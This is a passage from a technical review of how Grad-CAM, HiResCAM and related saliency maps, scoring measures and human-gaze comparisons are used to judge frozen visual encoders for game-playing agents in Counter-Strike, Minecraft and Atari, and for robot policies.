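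An earlier version of the study, which compared the smallest DINOv2 with two augmented end-to-end encoders in Counter-Strike, hints at the same thing. The DINOv2 agents matched the human player's actions most closely in training but then played poorly. Augmentation makes the training frames harder to fit, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, an agent that fits the training data closely and then plays poorly seems more likely to have memorised the data than to have lacked information.

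The researchers did test one other explanation. Pearce and Zhu had already cropped and shrunk the Counter-Strike frames before Schäfer's team resized them for the frozen encoders. To see whether this did damage, they processed Minecraft frames in the same way and retrained four agents, with two seeds each:

| Frozen encoder | Minecraft, original processing | Minecraft, processed like Counter-Strike |
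|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 32.00 | 32.00 |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 19.33 | 19.00 |
| FocalNet Large | 16.00 | 13.50 |
| Stable Diffusion autoencoder | 20.00 | 15.50 |

DINOv2 and CLIP lost almost nothing, so resizing alone probably doesn't explain their low Counter-Strike scores. But the test isn't conclusive, because a nearby tree remains recognizable after a loss of detail that could erase a distant enemy's head.

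The embedding might also lose the enemy's location, even though the encoder detects the enemy. Pearce and Zhu worried about this when designing their Counter-Strike agent, because networks for classifying photographs usually pool their features over the whole picture, which works for recognising an object but not for aiming at it. They therefore used only the first six stages of a pre-trained network, continued training it, and kept its output as an 18 × 10 grid with 112 channels, or 20,160 numbers. Most of the frozen encoders in Schäfer's study instead output a single vector of 384 to 2,816 numbers with no grid.

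Malyshau found some support for this idea in Quake. When the policy received more of a frozen encoder's patch tokens, the agent fought better and survived longer, although it didn't follow the route more reliably. The encoder was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from passing more of its output to the policy.

But lost position information can't fully explain the results in Counter-Strike. The Stable Diffusion autoencoder had the lowest score of all the frozen encoders, 0.87 kills per minute, even though its embedding keeps a full 32 × 32 grid. It was trained to reconstruct images, not to recognise objects in them, so its embedding may have preserved the enemy's location without making the enemy easy to identify.

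A probe for the enemies' positions would help separate these explanations. If it succeeded, the problem would be in the policy or its training. If it failed, the researchers' suggestion would look much stronger. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports a similar measurement for robot arms, where freezing DINOv2 lowered success from 97.0 to 77.2 percent and the share of variation a probe could explain from 0.81 to 0.24. Without such a result for Counter-Strike, the unclear maps are best treated as a correlate of the low scores, which missing augmentation could explain at least as well as missing information.

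## Comparing maps by eye and by measurement

Schäfer and colleagues compared their maps by eye, which is still the usual method. A human study in *Grad-CAM* provides some evidence that people can pick out the better of two networks this way. It used two image classifiers, VGG-16 and AlexNet, which had mean average precisions (an accuracy score out of 100) of 79.09 and 69.20 on a test set of photographs. The researchers kept only photographs for which both networks gave the same correct answer. They showed 54 crowd workers maps from both networks and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2 with positive numbers favouring VGG-16.

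The average rating was 1.27 with maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map to add fine detail, and 1.00 with maps from guided backpropagation alone. The workers favoured the better network, but most of that preference appeared with guided backpropagation alone. They never rated plain Grad-CAM heatmaps, the kind used in the game study.

The comparison of VGG-16 and AlexNet is weak evidence that ratings can rank game encoders. With only two models to order, a rating method unrelated to accuracy would be right half the time. The 22 game encoders form 231 pairs, many with similar scores. VGG-16 and AlexNet also have the same 14 × 14 grid in their last convolutional layer, while the game encoders' grids differ. The workers knew which object each map was meant to explain, but someone rating a map of a Minecraft frame must first guess what the agent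 ought to rely on, so the rating partly measures that guess.

Even with photographs, people often misread the maps. In another experiment, 43 workers saw maps for photographs containing two labelled objects and had to say which object each map was for. They were right 61.23 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

### Putting numbers on a map

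Several measures could replace comparison by eye, or at least check it. Suppose a heatmap has $N$ cells with values $m_i \geq 0$, and an object's mask $B$ is the set of cells covered by that object, such as an enemy in Counter-Strike. A game engine can often produce the mask automatically, but for old recordings someone has to draw it.

The simplest measure is the share of heat inside the mask:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} m_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

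If 6 of a map's 10 units of heat fall on the enemy, the enemy's share, $E$, is 0.6. Large objects, such as Minecraft's terrain, get a large share by chance. Dividing $E$ by the fraction of the frame that the object covers helps correct for this. A result of 1 means the object gets the same share as it would if the heat were spread evenly.

To measure overlap, one first turns the heatmap into a shape $T$, for example all cells with at least half the maximum value. The score is the area that $T$ and the mask share, divided by the area that they cover together:

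$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|T \cap B|}{|T \cup B|}$$

A perfect match scores 1. The score depends on the threshold, and it is lower for a map that marks only the enemy's head, even if the agent needs only the head to aim.

The pointing game looks only at the hottest point. It counts a hit if that point lies on the object and a miss otherwise:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

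*Grad-CAM* used a modified version of the pointing game that mapped each of a classifier's five most likely labels. If a label was wrong for the photograph, its map scored a hit by staying below a threshold everywhere. Grad-CAM scored 70.58 percent and the rival method c-MWP scored 60.30 percent. The threshold would be hard to apply to game encoders because the raw strength of a map isn't comparable between them. The original pointing game has a different weakness, because a map that always peaks at the centre of the frame would score 100 percent for the player's character in Minecraft Dungeons.

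Entropy measures how widely the heat is spread and needs no mask. With $p_i = m_i / \sum_j m_j$, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy of a heatmap is 0 when all the heat is in one cell and $\ln N$ when the heat is spread evenly over all $N$ cells. Dividing by $\ln N$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A low value means only that the heat is concentrated, and it may be concentrated on something irrelevant. For example, a map whose only hot cell covers a patch of sky has an entropy of 0.

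Rank correlation compares two maps with each other. If $d_i$ is the difference between cell $i$'s ranks in the two maps, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2 - 1)}$$

Suppose one encoder's map ranks four regions as enemy, doorway, wall, sky, and another's ranks them as doorway, enemy, wall, sky. The ranks of enemy and doorway each differ by 1 and the other two match, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Real heatmaps have many ties because ReLU sets many cells to zero. The usual remedy is to give tied cells their average rank and compute the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Using the signed map from before ReLU avoids most of the ties.

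### What grid size does to the scores

All these measures are sensitive to the size of the grid. Take a Counter-Strike frame that one encoder covers with 4 × 4 cells:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&4&0&3\\0&2&0&1\\0&0&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The enemy covers the cells with 4 and 2, and the edge of a wall covers the cells with 3 and 1. Now suppose a second encoder's map has exactly the same heat, averaged over a 2 × 2 grid:

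$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0.75\\0.5&0.25\end{bmatrix}$$

For the mask-based measures, the coarse map is enlarged by repeating each value over four small cells.

| Measure | 4 × 4 grid | 2 × 2 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heat on the enemy | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Share divided by the enemy's area | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Overlap, threshold at half the maximum | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Pointing game | hit | four cells tie, one of them on the enemy |
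| Entropy divided by $\ln N$ | 0.46 | 0.92 |

The second encoder looks far worse on every row, although its map contains the same information at a lower resolution. Ranking encoders by these scores would partly rank them by grid size. Averaging the finer map down to the coarser grid before scoring makes the two columns identical but loses detail. If the comparison includes CLIP ResNet50, every map has to be averaged down to 7 × 7 cells. Each cell then covers about 40 × 21 pixels of a 280 × 150 Counter-Strike frame, which is often a larger area than an enemy occupies.

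Rank correlation requires both maps to have the same grid. Enlarging both to 224 × 224 gives 50,176 pairs of pixels, but a 7 × 7 map still contains only 49 measurements. A significance test that treats the pixels as independent will therefore give p-values that are far too small.

### Comparisons of robot encoders

Researchers in robot control have compared encoders this way more often than researchers in games. *Bridging the Sim2Real Gap* (Yardi, Biruduganti and Ankile, 2025) reports Grad-CAM maps alongside two numerical scores for 23 encoders, using more than 50,000 simulated and real images of a robot arm assembling a small table. One score measures how well a linear probe predicts the robot's action from the frozen embedding, calculated as 1 minus the probe's mean squared error. The other measures how close the average embeddings of the simulated and real images are, because a policy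 trained in simulation needs them to match.

By these scores, MCR, a convolutional network trained on robot data, was the best encoder and DINOv2-B, the base-size DINOv2, was the worst. Yardi and colleagues found no clear focus in any of the DINOv2-B maps, whereas the MCR maps focused sharply on the gripper and the objects. They saw this as support for their scores.

The maps offer limited support because the researchers highlight only those of the top and bottom encoders, which they had already identified from the scores. This doesn't test whether the maps can predict the scores. A fairer test would have been to rank all 23 encoders by their maps first and then compare that ranking with the scores. The researchers also don't name the target or the target layer. The target matters because the encoders had no policy attached, and the layer matters because DINOv2-B is a transformer, whose map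 can be blank or misleading if the layer is badly chosen. No robot used any of the encoders, so the scores are still predictions. The researchers do describe the maps as supporting evidence only and call such visualisations inherently noisy.

*DynaFLIP* reports a similar contrast. Judged by eye, its own encoder's maps concentrated on the objects the robot was handling, while the other encoders' maps often fell on the background. The DynaFLIP encoder started as DINOv2 and was trained further on videos of people and robots, so a difference in architecture can't explain the contrast between it and DINOv2, although each still had its own policy.

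But the success rates are much closer than a contrast between focused and unfocused maps would suggest. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with written instructions, policies using the frozen DynaFLIP encoder succeeded in 41.5 percent of trials on average and those using frozen DINOv2 in 37.2 percent. DINOv2 was the best of the six alternatives, and on two of the five groups of tasks it beat DynaFLIP, by 75.0 to 70.5 percent and by 20.5 to 16.5 percent. (The published maps come from different simulated tasks and a simpler policy, so they can't explain these scores directly.)

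### When untidy maps go with good play

DINOv2's results in games are even harder to reconcile with its untidy robot heatmaps. A DINOv2 model ranked first among 22 encoders in both Minecraft and Minecraft Dungeons. In Minecraft Dungeons, it was the same base-size model that Yardi and colleagues ranked last. DINOv2 did poorly in Counter-Strike.

This undermines the general rule that a good encoder produces a concentrated map, though it doesn't show that the robot maps were wrong. Chopping a tree and assembling a table are different tasks, and an embedding that serves one may lack what the other needs. In Minecraft Dungeons, an agent has to know where it is in the level, which enemies are near and which way the path bends. A policy that combines all this could easily produce heat all over the frame. A concentrated map is more reasonable to expect in Counter-Strike, where the next action often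 depends on a single enemy.

The method can also produce scattered maps. In a transformer, the mixing of patches and the arbitrary zero point of the features could both scatter the heat. A convolutional network such as MCR tends to give smoother blobs for reasons unrelated to how useful it is to a robot. Before treating a scattered map as a fault of the encoder, one would want to see a tidy map from the same architecture on the same frame.

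*Feature Extractor or Decision Maker* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compares maps from two encoders with the same convolutional architecture. Each was trained end to end in the same scenes, one on a task where the robot had to reach for a mug and the other on a task where it had to reach for a box of spam. The maps were made with FullGrad, which adds up gradient contributions from the input and every layer, so there is no target layer to choose. Given the same picture of the spam task, the encoder trained on spam mainly highlighted the box, while the encoder trained on mugs highlighted the mugs. Only the training task differed, so the difference between the maps must reflect what the agents learned.

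The researchers backed this up by freezing the encoder from one task and training a new policy on it for a second task with the same scenes. When a real robot had to pick up a ball and place it in a bucket, success fell from 70 percent to zero with a simple policy and from 100 percent to zero with a stronger one. The baseline agent was trained end to end, so some of the drop could come from freezing the encoder. Comparing against a new policy trained on the second task's own frozen encoder would have isolated the effect of using the other task's encoder.

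The same study compared end-to-end training against four frozen encoders, and the maps are less helpful for this comparison. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are averages over four simulated tasks and several policies.

| Encoder | Average score | FullGrad maps |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end ResNet18 | 0.86 | concentrated on the objects of the task |
| ResNet18 trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.64 | large objects in general |
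| R3M, trained on first-person videos | 0.57 | too little heat on the objects in one task |
| MVP, a transformer | 0.53 | none, because the method didn't apply |
| VIP, trained to produce rewards | 0.15 | inconsistent |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the frozen encoders do worse because they fail to focus on task-related areas, and that the ImageNet encoder is the best of them because its features are unspecific but rich in information. Both could be true, but together they make a diffuse map a weakness in one encoder and a strength in another. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted the ranking of the encoders' scores from the maps alone.

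*Learning Visuomotor Policy for Multi-Robot Laser Tag Game* (Li and Zhao, 2026) also uses FullGrad maps, in a real-world shooting game where small robots hunt an opponent with laser beams. The trained policy's maps mostly highlight the enemy robot and obstacles, which the researchers call "consistent with human intuition". This is unsurprising, because the policy's input is a depth image combined with a heatmap in which a separate detector has already marked every robot with a bright blob.

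Li and Zhao compared several encoders by score but not by map. In simulated arenas that the robots hadn't trained in, agents with a frozen DINOv2 made 6.1 sustained hits per episode, compared with 14.3 for a frozen ResNet50 and 38.9 for Li and Zhao's own system. DINOv2 therefore did badly at aiming here as well as in Counter-Strike, and these two results agree with each other better than either agrees with how tidy a map looks.

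### Comparing agents with human gaze

Human eye movements provide a reference for heatmaps that doesn't depend on a researcher's guess about what matters. The main source for games is *Atari-HEAD* (2019), which recorded where people looked while playing 20 Atari games. The players could take their time over each frame, which made their gaze more precise than at normal speed. An agent reaches frames that no person saw, so researchers usually train a network on this data to predict where a person would look.

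Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared such predictions with the saliency maps of agents in six games. They used the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues rather than Grad-CAM, because gradient maps can highlight regions with no relevant objects. This choice favours agreement with people, because the same objection would apply to a map that correctly showed an agent relying on such a region.

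They used two measures. One is the ordinary correlation between the maps, which penalises extra heat and missing heat alike. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises an agent's map $P$ mainly for missing places where the gaze map $Q$ is high. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$\text{KL} = \sum_i Q_i \ln \frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

Both maps add up to 1, and a lower divergence is better. If a person looks only at the ball in Breakout, the divergence is $-\ln P_{\text{ball}}$, where $P_{\text{ball}}$ is the share of the heatmap's heat on the ball. A map with half its heat on the ball scores 0.69. A map spread evenly over 16 cells, one of which holds the ball, scores 2.77, and one with 99.9 percent of its heat on the paddle scores 6.91. A vague map therefore does better than a sharp map of the wrong object. The measure has this bias because people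 can use things they remember or see from the corner of their eye, so heat away from the gaze isn't necessarily a mistake.

A score for this divergence means little without a baseline from maps that should not agree. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides one by comparing gaze maps from each of six games with agents' maps from the same game and from the other five. Divergence was always lowest for the same game. For Breakout it was 2.09, against 3.80 to 11.13 for the other games. For the shooter Phoenix it was 3.55, only slightly below the 3.59 for an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. Widely spread Ms. Pac-Man maps could explain this.

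### Whether agreement with gaze predicts skill

As Guo and colleagues trained their agents, the average correlation between the agents' maps and human gaze rose from 0.170 to 0.320. Within each game, this match with gaze rose along with the score, and the two had an average correlation of 0.813. Almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with the score, so a control is useful. The maps' agreement with a map of movement on the screen correlated with the score at only 0.404, and their agreement with a map of eye-catching colours and edges at −0.258.

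A comparison of different agents is more relevant to choosing between encoders. Across six other learning algorithms, agreement between the agents' maps and human gaze had an average correlation of 0.631 with game score over five games. This is moderate evidence that agents with more human-like maps tend to play better, at least among agents trained from scratch on Atari.

An agent can be sensitive to the right things on the screen and still play badly. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, agents' maps matched human gaze more closely just before the agents lost a life than in ordinary frames. In one example, the map marks both Pac-Man and the ghost that Pac-Man is about to run into, but the agent still chose the wrong move. The agent in *CR-Eyes* (2026), which models how people sample the screen, similarly identified its avatar as the relevant object but couldn't turn that into effective play.

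At the other end of the scale, agents can play better than people without looking where people look. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to keep only the parts of the frame needed to predict a player's next action, once for human players and once for agents that outscored them on average. They then measured how much predicted gaze fell on those parts:

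$$a = \frac{1}{\bar{\Psi}} \sum_i \Psi_i\, \Gamma_i$$

Here $\Psi$ is the map of the parts the network kept, $\bar{\Psi}$ is its average, and $\Gamma$ is the predicted gaze. A score of 1 is chance level, as it is for the share of heat divided by area. The human players' maps scored 3.26 and the better-playing agents' maps scored 2.49.

Krauss and Yairi also trained agents that could use only the 16 percent of features where a person would probably look. These agents did poorly in all six games. When the 16 percent instead came from the network that had learned to predict human actions, the agents did slightly better on average than agents with the whole frame. People evidently use more than what they look at, so a map can be correct even if it differs from gaze.

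Gaze is more clearly useful as a training signal. Saran and colleagues added a penalty to behaviour cloning when the last convolutional layer had low activity where the human player had looked. With 15 minutes of play to copy, this raised scores in 19 of 20 games, by 95 percent on average. The average gains were larger for two other methods of learning from recordings (343 and 390 percent), but a few games dominated these figures, and the standard error of the 390 percent gain was over 200 percentage points.

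Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, also reduced activity wherever the person had not looked. Their method had the best average performance across 15 Atari games among the comparable methods they tried, though no method was best in every game. Both results show that gaze data can improve an encoder during training, but not that the encoder with the most gaze-like map is the best one to download. Both also concern raw activity in a layer, whereas Grad-CAM would weight that activity by its effect on the chosen action.

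Gaze would be a particularly weak reference in Counter-Strike. Players probably spend much of their time looking near the crosshair, so a plain blob in the middle of the screen could match their gaze quite well.

### Frames and seeds for a fair comparison

Whatever the measure, much of the result depends on which frames are used. Testing an agent on frames from its own play favours it, because an agent that never finds a tree produces no frames with a tree close by. Guo and colleagues randomly sampled 100 frames per game from the play of one kind of agent and used them for every agent. All the maps are then made from the same frames, but some agents may rarely have reached those situations. Krauss and Yairi drew half of their 1,024 frames from human play and half from agents' play. For the 22 encoders, an equivalent pool would have equal numbers of frames from every agent and some from human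 recordings that no agent had trained on.

Random sampling alone would fill the pool of frames with near-duplicates. Two neighbouring frames of Minecraft can be almost identical, so 1,000 frames from one run contain much less information than 1,000 frames from 100 runs. Sorting frames by a rule fixed in advance, such as whether an enemy is visible, also helps, because otherwise an encoder's average may depend mostly on how often the screen was empty.

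If people judge the maps, they shouldn't know which encoder made each one, because researchers who already know the scores can easily see the winning encoder's maps as focused. In the original human study, workers saw the two networks' maps in varying order and without the networks' names.

In Guo and colleagues' study, the maps of five agents that differed only in their random seed had an average correlation of 0.924. The agents' maps therefore differed much more from human gaze than they did between seeds. This figure is for blurring maps and one algorithm, though. Grad-CAM maps of game encoders could vary much more between seeds, so that variation has to be measured separately.

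A simple measure of how much two agents' maps differ is the distance $1 - \rho$, averaged over all frames. If encoders A and B have three seeds each, nine pairs of agents have different encoders and six pairs share one. If the average distance is 0.35 between encoders and 0.30 within them, maps from different encoders differ only slightly more than maps from the same encoder. If it is 0.60 between and 0.30 within, the encoders' maps differ by much more than the variation between seeds, and that difference needs explaining.

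More frames make these averages more precise but can't make up for too few seeds. With three seeds for each of two encoders, the six agents can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways. Even if grouping them by encoder gives the largest gap, that would happen by chance one time in ten. With four seeds per encoder there are 35 ways, which brings the chance below 3 percent.

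## When a map highlights regions the policy does not use

Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight and applies it across the whole frame, but the layers after the target layer can treat the same feature differently in different places. A Minecraft policy might learn to attack when wood is in the middle of the screen and to ignore wood in the bottom-right corner, where the handle of its tool appears in nearly every frame. Grad-CAM averages the policy's sensitivity to wood across these positions, so it can highlight both.

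This happened in the worked example with the trunk and the handle. The map peaked at the handle because the wood feature was strongest there, even though slightly increasing that feature there wouldn't have changed the attack logit.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed multiplying each feature value by the gradient in its own cell before adding up the channels:

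$$H_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

In the example, with $\odot$ for cell-by-cell multiplication, this gives

$$\begin{bmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}\odot\begin{bmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}-1 & -2\\ -1 & 0\end{bmatrix}\odot\begin{bmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}2 & -2\\ -1 & 0\end{bmatrix}$$

and ReLU leaves $\begin{bmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}$. Only the trunk is hot, whereas Grad-CAM gave $\begin{bmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{bmatrix}$.

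Averaging the gradients can also hide a region that matters. Suppose one channel of a Counter-Strike encoder responds to enemies and has four cells from left to right. An agent that aims well turns toward the enemy, so the gradients of the horizontal mouse output might be −3, −1, 1 and 3. Their average is 0, so Grad-CAM ignores the channel and the map is blank wherever the enemy stands. HiResCAM would mark an enemy in the rightmost cell with three times that cell's feature value. If the "all actions" in the game study included the mouse, this cancellation could have made enemies fainter on some of its Counter-Strike maps.

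### HiResCAM on photographs

HiResCAM is exact for one kind of network, in which a single fully connected layer turns the last feature maps into a score:

$$s = \sum_k\sum_{i,j} w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij} + b$$

The gradient is then $w^k_{ij}$, so $H_{ij}$ is the amount cell $(i,j)$ adds to the score. Grad-CAM replaces the separate weights with their average.

Draelos and Carin built two such networks from ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, trained them on photographs of 20 kinds of object, and measured how far each map was from the true contributions of the cells. HiResCAM's distance was always 0 by definition, because the true contributions are the HiResCAM map. Grad-CAM's distance was well above zero for every class, with averages in the ResNet ranging from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. This shows that the trained networks weighted the same feature differently in different places, by enough to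 change the maps.

Grad-CAM maps nevertheless matched object outlines slightly better than HiResCAM maps. The average overlap (IoU) was 31.8 percent for Grad-CAM and 29.1 percent for HiResCAM in the ResNet, and 29.4 and 28.9 percent in the DenseNet. In a separate test, 42 crowd workers compared pairs of maps for 250 image-class combinations. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, for example, they chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 53 percent of answers and HiResCAM in 26 percent.

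Highlighting regions the policy does not use makes it harder to compare encoders by eye, because people may prefer the less accurate map. If a policy recognises a tree by one strip of bark, a map that covers the whole trunk looks more sensible than a correct map that marks only the strip. The error can also make a network look worse than it is. On chest scans, Grad-CAM made a network appear to detect lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

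The proof doesn't extend to the game agents. Draelos and Carin state that neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee when several layers follow the last convolution, and the policy in the game study has two small networks with an LSTM between them. For these agents, HiResCAM still gives no heat to a cell whose gradient is zero in every channel.

### Heat where the network is blind

A network that provably can't see part of the image offers a stricter test, because any heat there must be an error. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, first analysed a small untrained network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer. They set to zero all the linear weights that connect to the lower half of the feature maps and drew the other weights at random. With more than 20 channels, the expected Grad-CAM value in any cell satisfies

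$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \;\geq\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2$$

Here $V$ is the number of channels, $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the grid sizes before and after pooling, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the random weights. The patch $m$ is the part of the image under the filter at that cell, and its norm $\lVert m\rVert_2$ is zero only if the patch is completely black. The bound is therefore positive wherever the image is not black, including in the half that the network ignores.

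The channel weights come from the upper half, but Grad-CAM multiplies them by feature maps that cover the whole image. In an untrained network, the weighted sum in a lower cell is as likely to be negative as positive. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average is above zero. The theorem concerns this average over many random networks; in any one network, a given lower cell has about an even chance of being blank.

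To test whether the problem persists after training, the researchers modified VGG-16. They removed its last pooling step, leaving a 14 × 14 grid, and permanently zeroed the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the next layer. Cells in the top five rows still draw on pixels well below them, so only the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows, or 24 percent of the image, cannot affect the network's output. The masked network reached 87.0 percent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 90.4 percent for the same network without the mask.

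The test used two sets of 100 images, each image with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind part. Images in one set combined pieces of two photographs, and those in the other came from an image generator. The score is the norm of the map in the blind area divided by the norm of the whole map, times 100. This is not the percentage of heat in the blind area, and a perfectly even map would score 49.

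| Method | Combined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Grad-CAM placed less heat in the blind area than an even map would, but still a substantial amount. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did about as badly, although they calculate each channel's weight without gradients, by masking the image or removing the channel and rerunning the network. The problem therefore comes from giving each channel a single weight, however that weight is calculated.

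HiResCAM scored 0 because the gradient in the bottom nine rows of the grid is exactly zero. But its enlarged maps were blank over the bottom 61 percent of the image, and pixels in more than half of that area can affect the network's output. They do so through cells higher up in the grid, so their heat appears there instead. HiResCAM corrects the error between cells, but it can't undo the mixing of positions before the target layer.

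Few real networks cannot use a quarter of the image at all, but a policy could learn to ignore fixed areas of a game screen almost as thoroughly, such as the tool in the player's hand or the row of items. The experiment would be easy to repeat with the Impala ResNet by setting the policy's first-layer weights for the bottom rows of the 15 × 15 grid to zero, retraining the agent, and measuring how much heat Grad-CAM still places there.

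### When the fault disappears

The two methods agree if average pooling comes directly after the target layer, as it does in the networks that CAM requires. The rest of the agent then computes the target from the channel means, $y = f(a_1, \dots, a_K)$, and by the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}\cdot\frac{1}{Z}$$

The gradient is again the same at every position, so $L = \mathrm{ReLU}(H)$. Draelos and Carin proved this for classifiers with one layer after the pooling, but the same argument holds for any $f$, including a policy with many layers and a memory.

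The game encoders mostly lack this protection at the layers that Schäfer and colleagues chose. The Impala ResNet flattens its feature grid, so the policy has separate weights for wood in the middle and wood in the corner. The Stable Diffusion autoencoder also passes its grid to the policy with positions intact. CLIP ResNet50 uses an attention operation instead of average pooling. In the FocalNets, the last focal modulation comes between the target layer and any pooling.

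For transformers whose embedding is the class token, the error takes a particular form. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, write the result of an attention operation for a single token as a weighted sum over the patches. If $s_i$ is the weight that the class token gives to patch $i$ in the last attention operation, and we hold these weights fixed, the gradient for channel $k$ of that patch is $s_i q_k$, where $q_k$ is the same for all patches. The usual version of Grad-CAM for transformers, which Wall and colleagues set out, averages this over the patches. With $\bar{s}$ for the average weight, the two signed maps are

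$$H_i = s_i\sum_k q_k x_i^k, \qquad L_i = \bar{s}\sum_k q_k x_i^k$$

where $x_i^k$ is the value of channel $k$ in patch $i$. In Grad-CAM, the individual attention weights have disappeared. The map shows how each patch would affect the logit if the class token weighted all patches equally. Take a Counter-Strike frame with just two patches:

| Patch | $\sum_k q_k x_i^k$ | Attention weight | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
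|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Wall | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The class token draws mainly on the enemy, yet Grad-CAM makes the wall the hottest patch. The effect is rarely this clear in real encoders, because they have several attention heads and changing a patch also changes the attention weights. But the same averaging takes place in each head. A transformer that averages its final patch tokens can have the same problem if the target layer comes before the last attention operation.

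Two encoders' Grad-CAM maps can therefore differ because averaging the gradients distorts one more than the other, even if both policies depend on the same parts of the screen. Comparing each encoder's Grad-CAM map with its HiResCAM map can reveal this distortion. The check takes little extra computation because both methods use the same feature maps and gradients, and the library used in the game study offers both. If an encoder's signed Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps are nearly identical across many frames, averaging isn't distorting its Grad-CAM maps much. If they disagree, its Grad-CAM maps are a poor basis for comparison with other encoders.

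### The case for Grad-CAM

When Grad-CAM and HiResCAM disagree, HiResCAM is not necessarily right. A zero gradient means only that a small change in the feature has no effect. Suppose the Minecraft policy attacks only when the agent is holding a tool, and the handle is so plainly visible that the attack logit's response to it has levelled off. The gradient at the handle would be zero, but removing the tool would greatly lower the logit. HiResCAM would leave the handle blank, while Grad-CAM might highlight it because wood affects the logit elsewhere on the screen. Grad-CAM would be right only by luck, so neither map is enough to establish what the agent relies on.

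HiResCAM is also more sensitive to the arbitrary zero point of transformer features. Adding a constant $c$ to a channel, with a correction in the next layer, shifts Grad-CAM's signed map equally in every cell, but it shifts HiResCAM's map by $c$ times each cell's own gradient, which changes the pattern. Grad-CAM's averaging may also cancel some of the variation in gradients from cell to cell, although this would help only if that variation is noise.

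The original tests also support Grad-CAM. VGG-16 has no average pooling before its fully connected layers, so it is exposed to the fault, but Grad-CAM still located objects about as well as CAM and agreed with occlusion maps better than the other methods did. That agreement was weak, and averaging may be one reason. Grad-CAM remains reasonable for finding roughly where an encoder detects the kinds of feature that matter to an action, but a hot cell does not show that the policy used that particular cell.

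### Random weights and random labels

More basically, a map should depend on what the network has learned. An edge detector draws plausible outlines around the objects in a photograph without using a network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed two tests to detect saliency methods that behave similarly.

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the image, and compares the maps before and after. The researchers did this in 17 stages for Inception v3, an image classifier, and also randomised each layer on its own. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it memorised more than 95 percent of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct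 labels.

Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. In the original Grad-CAM study, crowd workers used these two kinds of map to pick the better of two classifiers, so that result is even harder to apply to game encoders.

Grad-CAM's pass was not entirely clear-cut. Its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar as those of the methods that failed, according to the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the local patterns of two pictures. This may be partly because Grad-CAM maps are smooth blobs, which can score as similar on SSIM even when they mark different things.

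Passing these tests shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but the map can still be wrong. In the four-cell example, new weights would change the Grad-CAM map, yet the map for the original weights would still peak at the handle. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passes these tests, but it still highlighted the part of the image that their network could not use.

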